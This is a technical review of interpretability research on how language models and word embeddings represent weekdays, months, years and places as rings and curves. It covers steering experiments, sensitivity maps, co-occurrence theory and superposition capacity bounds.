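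Goodfire's own summary, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, describes seven clusters in a circle with a spline fitted through them, which is consistent with separate states. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four tasks and explicitly does not claim that a true smooth manifold exists, since its data are "finite and clustered". It points out that the spline requires a researcher to label the activations and to decide in advance that the days form a closed loop. Its own method needs neither, because it learns paths from the similarity of the model's outputs. This method kept the outputs more natural than the spline did for weekdays and months, but less natural for letters and ages. The spline is therefore a useful path between the days, but not the only one.

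### Steps at layer 2

Diksha Gupta, Rieke Fruengel and Stefan Heimersheim tested the continuous manifold assumption directly in *Spokes, not a Ring*, published in October 2026. They fitted a ring with the same kind of spline, but steered at layer 2 on the token that names the day, so that nearly the whole network would still process the change. Most of their results are for Llama-3.1-8B.

The experiments used ordinary sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." and measured the effect at the final full stop. Arithmetic questions force the model to answer with a day, which might by itself make the response look discrete. The seven day names receive 74% of the probability at the answer position in those questions, compared with 2% at the end of the ordinary sentences.

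As the researchers moved the activation around the ring in equal steps, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. Activations in later layers showed the same pattern, and the contrast grew from layer to layer. A continuous variable should produce a more even response.

They also measured sensitivity, which is how much a tiny change at layer 2 changes the activation at layer 28. Suppose the layer 2 activation has two coordinates. If raising the first by 0.01 moves the later activation by 0.03, and raising the second by 0.01 moves it by 0.04, the two sensitivities are 3 and 4, and the overall sensitivity is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The overall sensitivity is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of all the individual effects.

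A map of overall sensitivity on, inside and outside the ring had seven low regions, one at each day, which extended inwards and outwards like spokes. The table shows how many times more sensitive the models were between days than at the days themselves.

| Direction of the change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
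| Random direction at right angles to the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The figures along the ring confirm that the response comes in steps. The combined figures are the relevant ones for judging whether the points between days are abnormal activations, and they show a much smaller difference, only 12% in Llama and practically none in GPT-2 XL.

The day names amplify the sevenfold pattern but don't fully explain it. Steering around the ring changes their scores a lot, even when the model is very unlikely to output them. When the researchers excluded the 14 tokens for day names and recalculated the output probabilities, the changes became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. Random sets of other tokens showed the same pattern. The tokens that showed it most strongly were unrelated to weekdays, and their output vectors were no more similar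 to those of the day names than random tokens' vectors were.

### What low sensitivity shows

The argument from sensitivity depends on earlier experiments with ordinary prompts. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They moved the activation after the first layer in a straight line from one prompt's activation to the other's. The output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. In models with random weights, the output changed almost evenly. The jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models.

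Activations from real prompts tend to lie on plateaus, where small changes have little effect. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found less pronounced plateaus around artificial activations made by combining directions from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Low sensitivity therefore suggests that an activation is normal, and high sensitivity between the days suggests that the model rarely produces activations there.

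Superposition may explain plateaus. A model that computes with many overlapping directions has to suppress interference while preserving real features, so it should respond more to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change that mixes several. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found this in six models, including Llama-3.1-8B. In one example from Gemma-2-9B, they pushed a layer 2 activation along directions for wealth and gender. Their fitted formula implies that an equal mixture of the two needs a push about 6% larger than it would if the model had no preferred directions. Random directions showed no such effect.

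If plateaus do correct errors, the plateau around Monday means that later layers treat a small movement towards Tuesday as noise. If the ring encoded the time of day, those layers would then be discarding it.

But plateaus are too common for steps between days to be strong evidence by themselves. In a small model, Janiak and colleagues found an almost even response between similar prompts, such as one ending in "a cloud of mist" and one ending in "a cloud of dust". In larger models, the responses for similar and dissimilar prompts differed less. Steps might therefore appear between many pairs of words in Llama, including words for quantities that really are continuous. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know what causes plateaus or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies normal activations. Heimersheim took part in both the ordinary-prompt and feature-direction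 studies, so independent tests of the diagnostic would be useful.

### Why layer 28 gives a smoother answer

The smooth steering at layer 28 is compatible with the steps at layer 2. Only a few layers follow layer 28, so the output depends fairly directly on the activation there. Suppose that dependence is linear, and that the activation for Monday gives scores of 4 for "Monday" and 0 for "Tuesday", while the activation for Tuesday gives the reverse. A quarter of the way from Monday to Tuesday, the scores are 3 and 1, so "Monday" has 88% of the two words' combined probability. Halfway, each has 50%. The probabilities would shift just as smoothly between the activations for two unrelated words, so smoothness at this layer is poor evidence that the concept is continuous.

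Layer 2, by contrast, is followed by many nonlinear layers, which can shrink or enlarge small differences. To check that their different prompts weren't responsible, Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment on Wurgaft and colleagues' arithmetic questions. Steering the day's name at layer 2 again produced steps, and steering the last token at layer 28 produced a smooth change.

This comparison changes the token as well as the layer. That is hard to avoid, because the last token doesn't contain the answer at layer 2, and steering the day's name has no effect from about layer 22. As the arithmetic experiments showed, the two tokens also hold different days. The day's name holds the day in the question, and the last token holds the day in the answer, after the addition. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the model would have finished computing the geometry. Their results show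 how to move the answer smoothly from one day to the next, but not whether the model ever uses a position between two days while working out the answer.

### Time of day

Gupta and colleagues measured how far sentences such as "It was 11 pm on Monday" shifted the activation around the ring. Times early in the day moved it towards the previous day and late times moved it towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had found. But the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the ring were evenly spaced and represented continuous time, with each day's position marking noon, 11 p.m. on Monday would be 11/24 of the way to Tuesday, or about 24 degrees. Words unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the activation about as much as the times of day did.

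The model represents the hour, but 99.8% of the variation between hours was outside the plane of the ring. The first principal component mostly tracked clock time, while the ring lay in the second and third.

A steering experiment tested whether the small shifts affect the hour the model predicts. The prompts ended just before an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and the researchers calculated the average predicted hour. They then moved the activation at "Wednesday" up to halfway along the ring towards Tuesday or Thursday. If the ring represented continuous time, the halfway point would be midnight. The average predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute.

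They also built a direction from the difference between "late" and "early" sentences and removed its component along the ring. Moving the activation the same distance along this direction made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on which way they moved it. The prompts could therefore reveal a change in the time of day, but movement around the ring didn't cause one. This is the clearest evidence against the arcs representing time, and unlike the sensitivity maps, it doesn't depend on how we interpret plateaus.

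### Monday or Wednesday

Positions between days could instead represent uncertainty about which day it is. To test this, Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They varied the wording in five steps, from certainty about the first day to certainty about the second, and recorded the activation at the final full stop.

Averages can be misleading here. If half the activations for "Monday or Wednesday" were at Monday and half at Wednesday, their average would point exactly towards Tuesday, at 0.62 of the ring's radius. The researchers therefore looked at individual activations and separated the two groups before averaging.

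When the days were two or three apart, the activations formed two clusters, each lined up with one of the days. As the sentence became less certain, the clusters moved towards the centre instead of around the ring. When the sentence made both days equally likely, the average distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than when it was certain. For days two apart, this distance fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the typical distance from the nearest spoke stayed at around 0.2 days. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including odds and percentages, gave the same pattern.

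For neighbouring days, the two clusters overlapped too much to separate cleanly. This is a significant gap, because a continuous ring would most plausibly represent uncertainty on the arc between neighbours. The clear results came from days further apart, where there was less reason to expect movement around the ring, since a model that put "Monday or Wednesday" halfway between the two days would confuse it with Tuesday.

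Wurgaft and colleagues also linked uncertainty to something other than the angle in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Asking it to add up to 20 days made it less sure of its answers. When they averaged the activations for small and large additions separately, each group formed its own circle, and together the circles formed a shape like a curved cylinder. Steering around the circles for larger additions still moved the answer through the days in order, but spread the probability over more of them. Uncertainty thus moved the activations to a different circle rather than into the gaps between days.

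### Weekdays in ordinary text

The arcs might represent something other than time or uncertainty. To search more broadly, Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Each was 16 tokens long and ended in the name of a day. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring at layer 28 and plotted the rest in that plane.

The points appeared to fill the gaps between days, with a typical distance from the centre of their own day's cluster of 0.65 of the ring's radius, compared with 0.90 between neighbouring days. But the preceding text can shift all seven days together, which can look like movement around the ring. For example, if the text adds (−0.2, 0.4) to every day, Monday moves from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.4), at an angle of 27 degrees, about halfway to Tuesday's original angle. Tuesday moves by the same amount, so the distance between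 the two days stays the same.

To remove these shared shifts, the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days. They then subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. The typical distance fell to 0.23 of the radius, and the points formed seven distinct clusters. Subtracting the average wouldn't have hidden movement around the ring, because rotating a ring about its centre doesn't change its average. The rings from different excerpts kept nearly the same orientation, so the context mostly shifted the rings without rotating them.

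Ordinary text might leave the arcs empty for a simpler reason, which is word order. English usually puts the time of day after the day, as in "Monday evening", and an activation can't draw on later tokens, so the activation at "Monday" can't contain "evening". The artificial sentences avoid this problem by putting the time first, but a model trained on ordinary text has few chances to learn to encode the time of day at the day's token.

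The search also covered only excerpts that end in the name of a day, so it can't rule out that other words, such as "weekend", occupy the gaps.

### A concept with seven values

Weekdays have become the standard example of a manifold because their ring is so clear, but they are a poor example of a continuous concept. There is no day between Monday and Tuesday, so a model can represent weekdays well without representing anything between them. Gupta and colleagues make this point and suggest testing colour, which varies continuously. Their results don't show that the curves found for continuous quantities are also sets of separate states. They also didn't test months, where "early March" and "late March" are ordinary expressions and the seasons provide further values.

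For weekdays, the evidence favours seven states over a continuous ring, mainly because neither time nor the tested forms of uncertainty moved the model's activations around the ring in a way that mattered. Seven separate states would be weaker evidence against the linear hypothesis than a continuous ring. If an activation's angle only determines which day is meant, and its length reflects how certain the model is, each day's direction can count as a one-dimensional feature. The ring then contradicts only the expectation that different features have nearly orthogonal directions, though the order of the days around it still needs an explanation.

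## Theory from word statistics: why calendar words form a circle

The order of the months around the ring may come from the models' training text. Words for nearby times of year appear close together more often than words for distant ones. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves that this pattern is enough to put the months on a circle in word-embedding models, which give each word one fixed vector. These models do no arithmetic, and their training includes no explicit signal that the year repeats.

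### From word counts to vectors

Word-embedding algorithms such as word2vec learn only from co-occurrence. Let Pᵢ be the probability that a word picked at random from the text is word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability that a random pair of nearby words consists of i and j. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M measures the departure from this:

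Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

The entry is 0 when two words appear together as often as chance predicts, 0.67 when they appear together twice that often, and −0.67 when they appear together half that often. For most pairs it is close to the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ), a standard measure of association.

*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) showed that training word2vec is roughly equivalent to choosing vectors whose inner products match the entries of M with the least squared error. The match can't be exact, because the vectors have far fewer dimensions than there are words.

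The best choice uses the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one for each word, that M only multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue. If v is an eigenvector of length 1 with a positive eigenvalue λ, then √λ·vᵢ is one coordinate of word i's vector. A model with 1,000 dimensions uses the 1,000 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The geometry of the word vectors therefore follows from the counts.

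### Four seasons by hand

Suppose the entries of M for the four seasons are as follows.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last number wrapping around to the front. A matrix with this property is circulant. This one has four eigenvectors:

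| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.2 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1.0 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1.0 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.6 |

As a check on the second list, multiplying it by the winter row gives 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0, and multiplying it by the spring row gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. The summer and autumn rows give −1.0 and 0, so the matrix returns the same list times 1.0.

The first eigenvector has the same value for every season, so subtracting the average vector, as principal component analysis does, removes it. The next two, scaled to length 1, put winter at (0.71, 0), spring at (0, 0.71), summer at (−0.71, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.71), so the seasons lie on a circle in order. The last eigenvector adds a third coordinate, 0.39 for winter and summer and −0.39 for spring and autumn, which bends the ring up and down like the edge of a saddle.

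The circle comes first because neighbouring seasons co-occur more than opposite ones (0.4 versus 0.2). If both numbers were 0.3, the last three eigenvalues would all be 0.9 and no plane would stand out. The seasons would then be equally far apart, at the corners of a tetrahedron, as they would be if each had its own orthogonal direction.

*Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (2026) draws the same contrast from a theory of a language model's output vectors. The theory predicts equal spacing for interchangeable words such as "fork", "knife" and "plate", and a circulant pattern for the weekdays, because the days follow one another in a cycle.

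### Twelve months

Suppose that for months i and j, Mᵢⱼ depends only on the number of months d between them, and call it C(d). Karkada and Korchinski's team call this translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount leaves Mᵢⱼ unchanged. January and February, for example, would co-occur as strongly, relative to chance, as November and December.

Number the months m = 1 to 12 and take a wave that completes k cycles a year, with the value cos(30°·km) at month m. Multiplying it by the matrix gives

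Σ C(d) cos(30°·k(m + d)) = cos(30°·km) × Σ C(d) cos(30°·kd),

where d runs over the twelve possible shifts. The terms with sines have dropped out because C is the same for d months forwards and d months back. The result is the original wave times a number that does not depend on m, so the wave is an eigenvector. The sine wave with the same k has the same eigenvalue, so most waves come in pairs. Plotting the pair with k = 1 puts each month 30 degrees after the last.

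Symmetry alone doesn't ensure that this pair comes first. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and tests it on the major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Like the months, the chords have a twelve-step symmetry, but their leading pair produces the circle of fifths, in which neighbouring chords are seven semitones apart, rather than the order of pitch. Months appear in calendar order because their co-occurrence falls as the time between them increases.

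In Wikipedia, this fall is close to exponential. Karkada and colleagues rescale the year to a length of 2 and write σ for the distance over which the exponential shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7. As the number of points on the circle grows, the variance along each component of the nth pair becomes proportional to

aₙ² = 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²).

With σ = 1, which is half a year, the first three pairs compare as follows.

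| Cycles per year | aₙ² | First pair divided by this pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.184 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.049 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 8.3 |

The version of the formula for exactly twelve months gives 3.5 instead of 3.7. The plane of the circle then accounts for 61% of the variation among the months, whereas any plane would account for 18% if the months were all equally far apart.

The first ratio stays below 4 for every value of σ, so the theory predicts a ring that is never quite flat. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, had already found such rings in Mistral 7B. They took the activations for days and months that Engels and colleagues had extracted with a sparse autoencoder, scaled them to length 1 and plotted three components instead of two. Both rings rose and fell along the third component. The second pair of waves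 would produce such a bend, and Karkada and colleagues call the resulting shapes "Calendar Pringles", after the saddle-shaped crisps.

### Years form an open curve

Years do not wrap around, so their matrix isn't circulant. Karkada and colleagues prove that if co-occurrence still falls exponentially with the time between two years, the components are again sines and cosines. But the waves no longer come in pairs, and they need not complete a whole number of cycles.

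Let time x run from −1 for the first year to 1 for the last, again with σ = 1. The first component is proportional to sin(2.03x), which is low for early years and high for late ones. The second is proportional to cos(3.29x) plus a constant, which is high in the middle and low at both ends. Plotted together, they form an arch, and the later components, which oscillate faster, add ripples to it.

This explains the puzzling circle of twentieth-century years in GPT-2. In a two-dimensional plot, years can curve most of the way around a ring without the curve joining 1999 back to 1900. Modell and colleagues examined the same GPT-2 activations in three dimensions and found a single winding curve. A year's position along the curve had a rank correlation of over 0.99 with the date.

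The word vectors for years also show where the assumption of symmetry fails. The curve has kinks at the years of the two world wars, which Karkada and colleagues attribute to the large number of Wikipedia articles about those years. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, years that share their last digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, have unusually similar activations because the model reads a year one digit at a time.

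### Why a linear probe can read the date

Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes recovered dates and places from activations, and the theory explains how this is possible when the representations lie on a curve. If the components are waves, a probe can weight them and add them up to approximate the date, in the same way that a Fourier series approximates a function:

x = (2/π)(sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …).

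A probe that uses only the first few components cuts the series short. For a sequence that wraps around and has many evenly spaced points, the probe misses the following share of the variance in x.

| Components | Variance missed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 39% |
| 4 | 24% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 20 | 6% |

Doubling the number of components roughly halves the error. According to Karkada and colleagues' general bound, halving the error on a two-dimensional map takes about four times as many components.

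The error falls slowly because the coordinate jumps where the sequence wraps around, as the month number does between December and January. Years have no such jump. In the example with σ = 1, the first component holds only 45% of the variation among the vectors but explains 95% of the variance in the date, so a probe could read the year almost perfectly from that one direction.

Karkada and colleagues used word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020 to test the predicted decline in error. They fitted probes to 60 randomly chosen years and tested them on the rest. The error on the training years fell at about the predicted rate. The error on the test years spiked when the number of components reached 60, because a probe with as many weights as examples can fit the examples perfectly and still generalise badly. Penalising large weights removed the spike.

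### Prediction against observation

For their main tests, Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs up to 16 words apart in 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They fitted the exponential curve to the counts for months and years, calculated the predicted shapes, and compared them with word vectors and with activations from Gemma 2 2B. The month prompts had the form "The month of the year is January". The predictions, word vectors and activations look very similar, both in plots and in their patterns of inner products. When the researchers treated phrases such as "January 1" as single words, the vectors for the 365 dates also followed the predicted waves, so in word vectors, dates are real inputs that lie between the months.

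Storan and colleagues measured how closely the months match the theory, using a much smaller sample of Wikipedia with 17 million words. Replacing the entry in M for each pair of months with the average for pairs the same distance apart preserved 87% of the variation, so translation symmetry holds well but not exactly. Successive months were a median of 31 degrees apart in the plane of the first two components, against a prediction of 30, and 66 degrees apart in the plane of the next two, against a prediction of 60. Over all four components, the observed and predicted vectors for a month had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the month names.

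Both groups calculated their word vectors directly from the eigenvectors of M instead of training word2vec. The agreement therefore shows that real counts are close to symmetric, but it doesn't test the step from counts to trained vectors, which relies on the 2025 paper.

The real counts differ from the simple theory in two ways. First, how often a month's name appears near itself doesn't fit the exponential curve. This adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, so it changes ratios such as 3.5 but not the order of the eigenvalues. Second, about half of M's eigenvalues are negative, whereas the main proofs assume that none are. A more general proof allows negative eigenvalues, but it requires the symmetry to hold for another matrix that is harder to estimate. Karkada and colleagues say this is why they usually get the absolute size of the waves wrong, although they get the relative sizes and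 the frequencies right.

For places, the researchers used the 48 contiguous US states and assumed that co-occurrence falls with distance on the map. Because states are not evenly spaced, they had to compute the eigenvectors numerically, and they chose the rate of decline by eye. The leading components varied slowly across the map, as did those of word vectors, a Google text-embedding model and Gemma 2 2B. For Gemma, they left out the first component, which mostly marked states with two-token names, such as New York.

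They did not test the days of the week. The theory applies to them if their co-occurrence depends only on the number of days between them, but a strong contrast between working days and weekends could break that symmetry.

### Removing the months from each other's company

To test whether the circle simply reflects lists and date ranges, such as "January, February, March" or "from June to August", Karkada and colleagues set the entry of M to zero for every pair of months, as if month names appeared near each other only by chance. They then calculated 1,000-dimensional word vectors from the altered matrix.

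The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products between their vectors were close to the values the researchers had deleted.

The information came from other words, such as "ski", which appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach", which shows the reverse pattern. Suppose the vector for "ski" is (1, 0), and fitting the counts requires both December and January to have an inner product of 1 with it. Both months then have 1 as their first coordinate, which contributes 1 to their inner product with each other, even though the target in the altered matrix is 0. Other coordinates could cancel this contribution if there were enough of them. But with only 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the model can't fit every entry, and its total error is lower when it fits the entries for many seasonal words rather than those for a few pairs of months.

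Karkada and colleagues confirmed this on a small scale. Using only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again with no co-occurrence between months, they recovered the circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order. In a larger test, the error fell as they added helper words, and it fell faster with strongly seasonal words than with random ones. They had identified the seasonal words by their association with the months, so the test shows that the vocabulary contains enough information to rebuild the circle, but not that every group of words does.

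They explain both the circle and its robustness with a hidden variable, the time of year. Each word is most common in a particular season, and its frequency falls off symmetrically before and after. Two words therefore co-occur more often the closer their seasons are, which produces translation symmetry without assuming it. The leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while deleting the month pairs changes only 144 entries, so when there are many seasonal words, the deletion hardly affects the leading eigenvectors.

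Karkada and colleagues altered the counts used to compute word vectors, but did not retrain a language model on altered text. It is also less clear whether the weekdays would still form a circle after the same change, since few words are associated with Tuesday the way "ski" is associated with winter.

### Directions and circles from the same counts

The same kind of matrix can also produce a single direction for each attribute of words like "king" and "queen". In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025) developed a theory for words that differ in yes-or-no attributes, such as male or female and royal or not. When the attributes influence co-occurrence independently, each one gets its own direction, and vector arithmetic can solve analogies.

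Karkada and colleagues combine the two theories. In their model, each word has a season and several yes-or-no attributes, which affect co-occurrence separately. Suppose a shared season doubles the chance that two words appear together and a shared attribute triples it. Sharing both multiplies the chance by six, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum, log 2 + log 3. The season and the attributes therefore contribute separate terms to M, and its eigenvectors represent them in orthogonal subspaces.

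In this model, each word vector is a sum of contributions, as the broader linear hypothesis requires, but not every contribution lies along a line. The model represents a property with two values as a direction and a position in a cycle as a circle plus higher-frequency waves.

### "May"

The word "may" is usually a verb, as in "it may rain". Its co-occurrence counts mix the verb with the month, and its word vector lies away from the circle. Karkada and colleagues left "may" out when they calculated the principal components of the months' word vectors.

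A language model can use context to tell the two meanings of "May" apart. When the researchers gave Gemma 2 2B only the names of the months, "May" stayed out of place in every layer. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", it moved towards its place on the circle from layer to layer. A theory of fixed word vectors cannot describe this process, a limitation that Karkada and colleagues acknowledge.

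### Distance along the curve

Modell and colleagues study the same shapes by starting from the concept instead of the text. They define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between each pair. For dates, the distance is the number of days between them, counted the shorter way around the year. Their first hypothesis is that each value has its own direction and that nearby values have similar directions. If so, the representations have the same basic shape as the concept, so a cycle becomes a closed loop and a timeline becomes an open curve.

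Their second hypothesis is that the cosine similarity between nearby values depends on the squared distance d² between them and falls as d² grows. Suppose the similarity is about 1 − bd² for small d. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, or about 2bd², so the vectors are about √(2b)·d apart. Adding up many small steps shows that the length of any path along the curve is √(2b) times the corresponding distance in the concept.

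They tested this on an OpenAI model's text embeddings of colours and dates, and on GPT-2's activations for years. The colours formed a loop in colour-wheel order, though the distances matched only weakly. For dates, distance along the curve correlated at 0.97 with distance in the calendar.

The years didn't fit at first because recent ones were too far apart. They fit with a correlation of 0.99 once the researchers measured time by the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The researchers chose the scale after the simple one had failed, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful advance prediction would be. If the logarithmic scale is right, the years in GPT-2 lack the symmetry under shifts in ordinary time that Karkada and colleagues' theory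 assumes.

The two theories also make different predictions for dates that are very close together. With an exponential decline, similarity falls in proportion to the gap between two dates, not its square, so halving the gap reduces the distance between their vectors by a factor of only 1.4. The measured length of the path through the vectors would then grow without limit as the steps became finer. Keeping only the first few waves restores a smooth curve of finite length. This may be why Modell and colleagues usually found a match with calendar distances only after reducing the text-embedding vectors to a few principal components.

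Another suggested reason for the bends is that extra dimensions let the next layer compute more functions of a value with a single linear step. On a flat ring of twelve months, the best linear function for "is it January?" accounts for 18% of the variance, and adding the second pair of waves raises this to 36%. The bends could be useful to the model or a by-product of word counts, and we can't tell which from the shape alone.

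Their result about path lengths doesn't apply if weekdays are seven separate states. Karkada and colleagues' theory still applies, because it needs only the counts for the words themselves. It predicts an ordered ring of weekdays whether or not the points between them mean anything.

### From word vectors to language models

The proofs cover word vectors, and the argument for extending them to language models is that the representations in both have matching shapes. Storan and colleagues also say that applying their theorems to activations rests on an empirical premise. The premise is reasonable because language models learn from the same text and, according to several studies that Karkada and colleagues cite, learn simple correlations between words before more complicated ones.

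*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) measures how much co-occurrence explains about the way representations change from layer to layer. It predicts the average activation of each of 1,000 common tokens at every layer, starting from the model's own input vectors and using its own weights. The paper compares versions of this prediction that differ in how tokens exchange information. The table gives the average cosine similarity between predicted and actual activations, after subtracting the overall average.

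| How tokens exchange information | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's average attention | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Co-occurrence counts in place of attention | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| No exchange, each token alone | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Co-occurrence closed only about a third of the gap between the last row and the first in GPT-2, and about a quarter in Gemma. Adler and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence alone can't explain a model's geometry. However, the input vectors may already contain the circle of months, so their experiment is better evidence about how the layers transform such shapes than about where the shapes come from.

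Explaining how the circle arises does not show that a model computes with it. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a case in which the language model Qwen compares numbers using a linear representation, although other work has found that models also place numbers on curves. According to the theory, the ring of months arises because it helps predict which words appear together, so a model could have the ring without ever needing to add months. That would explain why GPT-2 has the rings but can't do calendar arithmetic.

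## Theory of capacity: how many features fit when some need a plane

Arranging weekdays in a ring might also save space, since a flat ring takes up two dimensions while seven separate directions take up seven. How much a model gains from this depends on how many features an activation can hold and on how later layers read them. The original superposition account covers only features that lie along lines, so it has to be revised before it can apply to rings.

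### From lines to planes

Engels and colleagues restate the original account as the one-dimensional superposition hypothesis. An activation h with d dimensions is a sum

h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Each fᵢ is a single number, the value of feature i, and is zero for most texts. There are far more features than dimensions, and the inner product of any two of the vectors vᵢ lies between −δ and δ, where δ is small.

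Their multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis changes the terms of the sum:

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

Now each fᵢ is a short list of numbers that forms an irreducible feature, and the matrix Vᵢ maps it into a subspace. For the day of the week, the list is (cos θ, sin θ), and the two columns of V are the axes of the ring's plane. Any unit vector in one feature's subspace must have an inner product between −δ and δ with any unit vector in another feature's subspace. This limit does not apply within a subspace, so the vectors for Monday and Tuesday can be as close as their positions on the ring require.

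Engels and colleagues call this a stricter version of the first hypothesis. An activation that fits the second formula also fits the first, because we can split every plane into two axes and count each axis as a feature. The reverse doesn't hold, because the second formula requires features to be irreducible and whole subspaces, not just their axes, to be nearly orthogonal. Suppose one plane has orthogonal axes u₁ and u₂, another has orthogonal axes w₁ and w₂, and each u has an inner product of 0.1 with each w. The diagonals (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and (w₁ + w₂)/√2 then have an inner product of 0.2. If the four inner products were 0.5, the diagonals would have an inner product of 1, and the two planes would share a line.

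In Mistral, the search for rings used a cosine similarity cut-off of 0.5 to separate clusters of dictionary elements. Engels and colleagues argue that such clusters span nearly orthogonal subspaces by construction, but a cut-off that high does not guarantee this. It is therefore still an assumption that the ring's plane is nearly orthogonal to everything else in the model.

### How many planes fit

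For single vectors, a classical result by Johnson and Lindenstrauss guarantees room for exp(Cdδ²) nearly orthogonal directions, where C is a constant. Engels and colleagues extend it to subspaces of up to D dimensions. They prove that at least

(1/D) exp(Cdδ²/D²)

of them fit, and that no more than exp(C′(d − D)δ² log(1/δ)) do. (The theorem as printed has a slightly different upper limit, but this is the one that the proof derives.) Both numbers grow exponentially with d, so a model can hold a great many planes.

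The proof of the lower bound groups nearly orthogonal vectors into sets of D. As the diagonals showed, small overlaps between axes can add up, so the axes have to be about D times closer to orthogonal than the subspaces. This divides the exponent by D². For planes, the guaranteed number is half the fourth root of the number for lines, so a space guaranteed to fit a trillion lines is guaranteed to fit only 500 planes.

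Engels and colleagues acknowledge an exponential gap between their two bounds. They say that if the lower bound were close to the truth, models would have a strong incentive to represent each feature in as few dimensions as possible. For planes, the lower bound is not close, because its proof allows for the worst case, in which all the small overlaps line up, and in random planes they rarely do. With 4,096 dimensions, the width of Mistral 7B, the largest overlap is about 0.11 among a million random lines and about 0.12 among a million random planes. *On block coherence of frames* (2013) reports that random subspaces also come within a small multiple of the best possible arrangement when they are much larger, with a dimension that grows in proportion to the whole space. The packing argument therefore gives little reason to expect models to avoid planes.

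### Reading fifty features at once

Interference from several active features adds up, so small overlaps between pairs aren't enough. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions it takes to store m features so that a decoder can read all of them whenever at most k are active. The table gives their formulas for a million features with at most 50 active, using natural logarithms.

| Decoder | Dimensions | m = 1,000,000, k = 50 |
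|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, enough | k log(m/k) | 500 |
| Linear, at least | k² log(m/k) / log k | 6,300 |
| Linear, enough | k² log m | 35,000 |

All three formulas leave out constants, so the last column shows how the requirements compare, not how many dimensions a real model needs. The constants can be large. To keep readings within 0.5 of the correct value, the construction behind the last row needs about 550,000 dimensions, which is not much of a reduction from a million.

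The first row is a standard result from compressed sensing. Of all the lists of feature values that would produce the activation, the decoder picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. Like the sparse autoencoder in the earlier example, it would rebuild (1.2, 1.6) from (0.6, 0.8) alone instead of from (1, 0) and (0, 1). An inner product with (1, 0) would give 1.2 even though that feature is absent.

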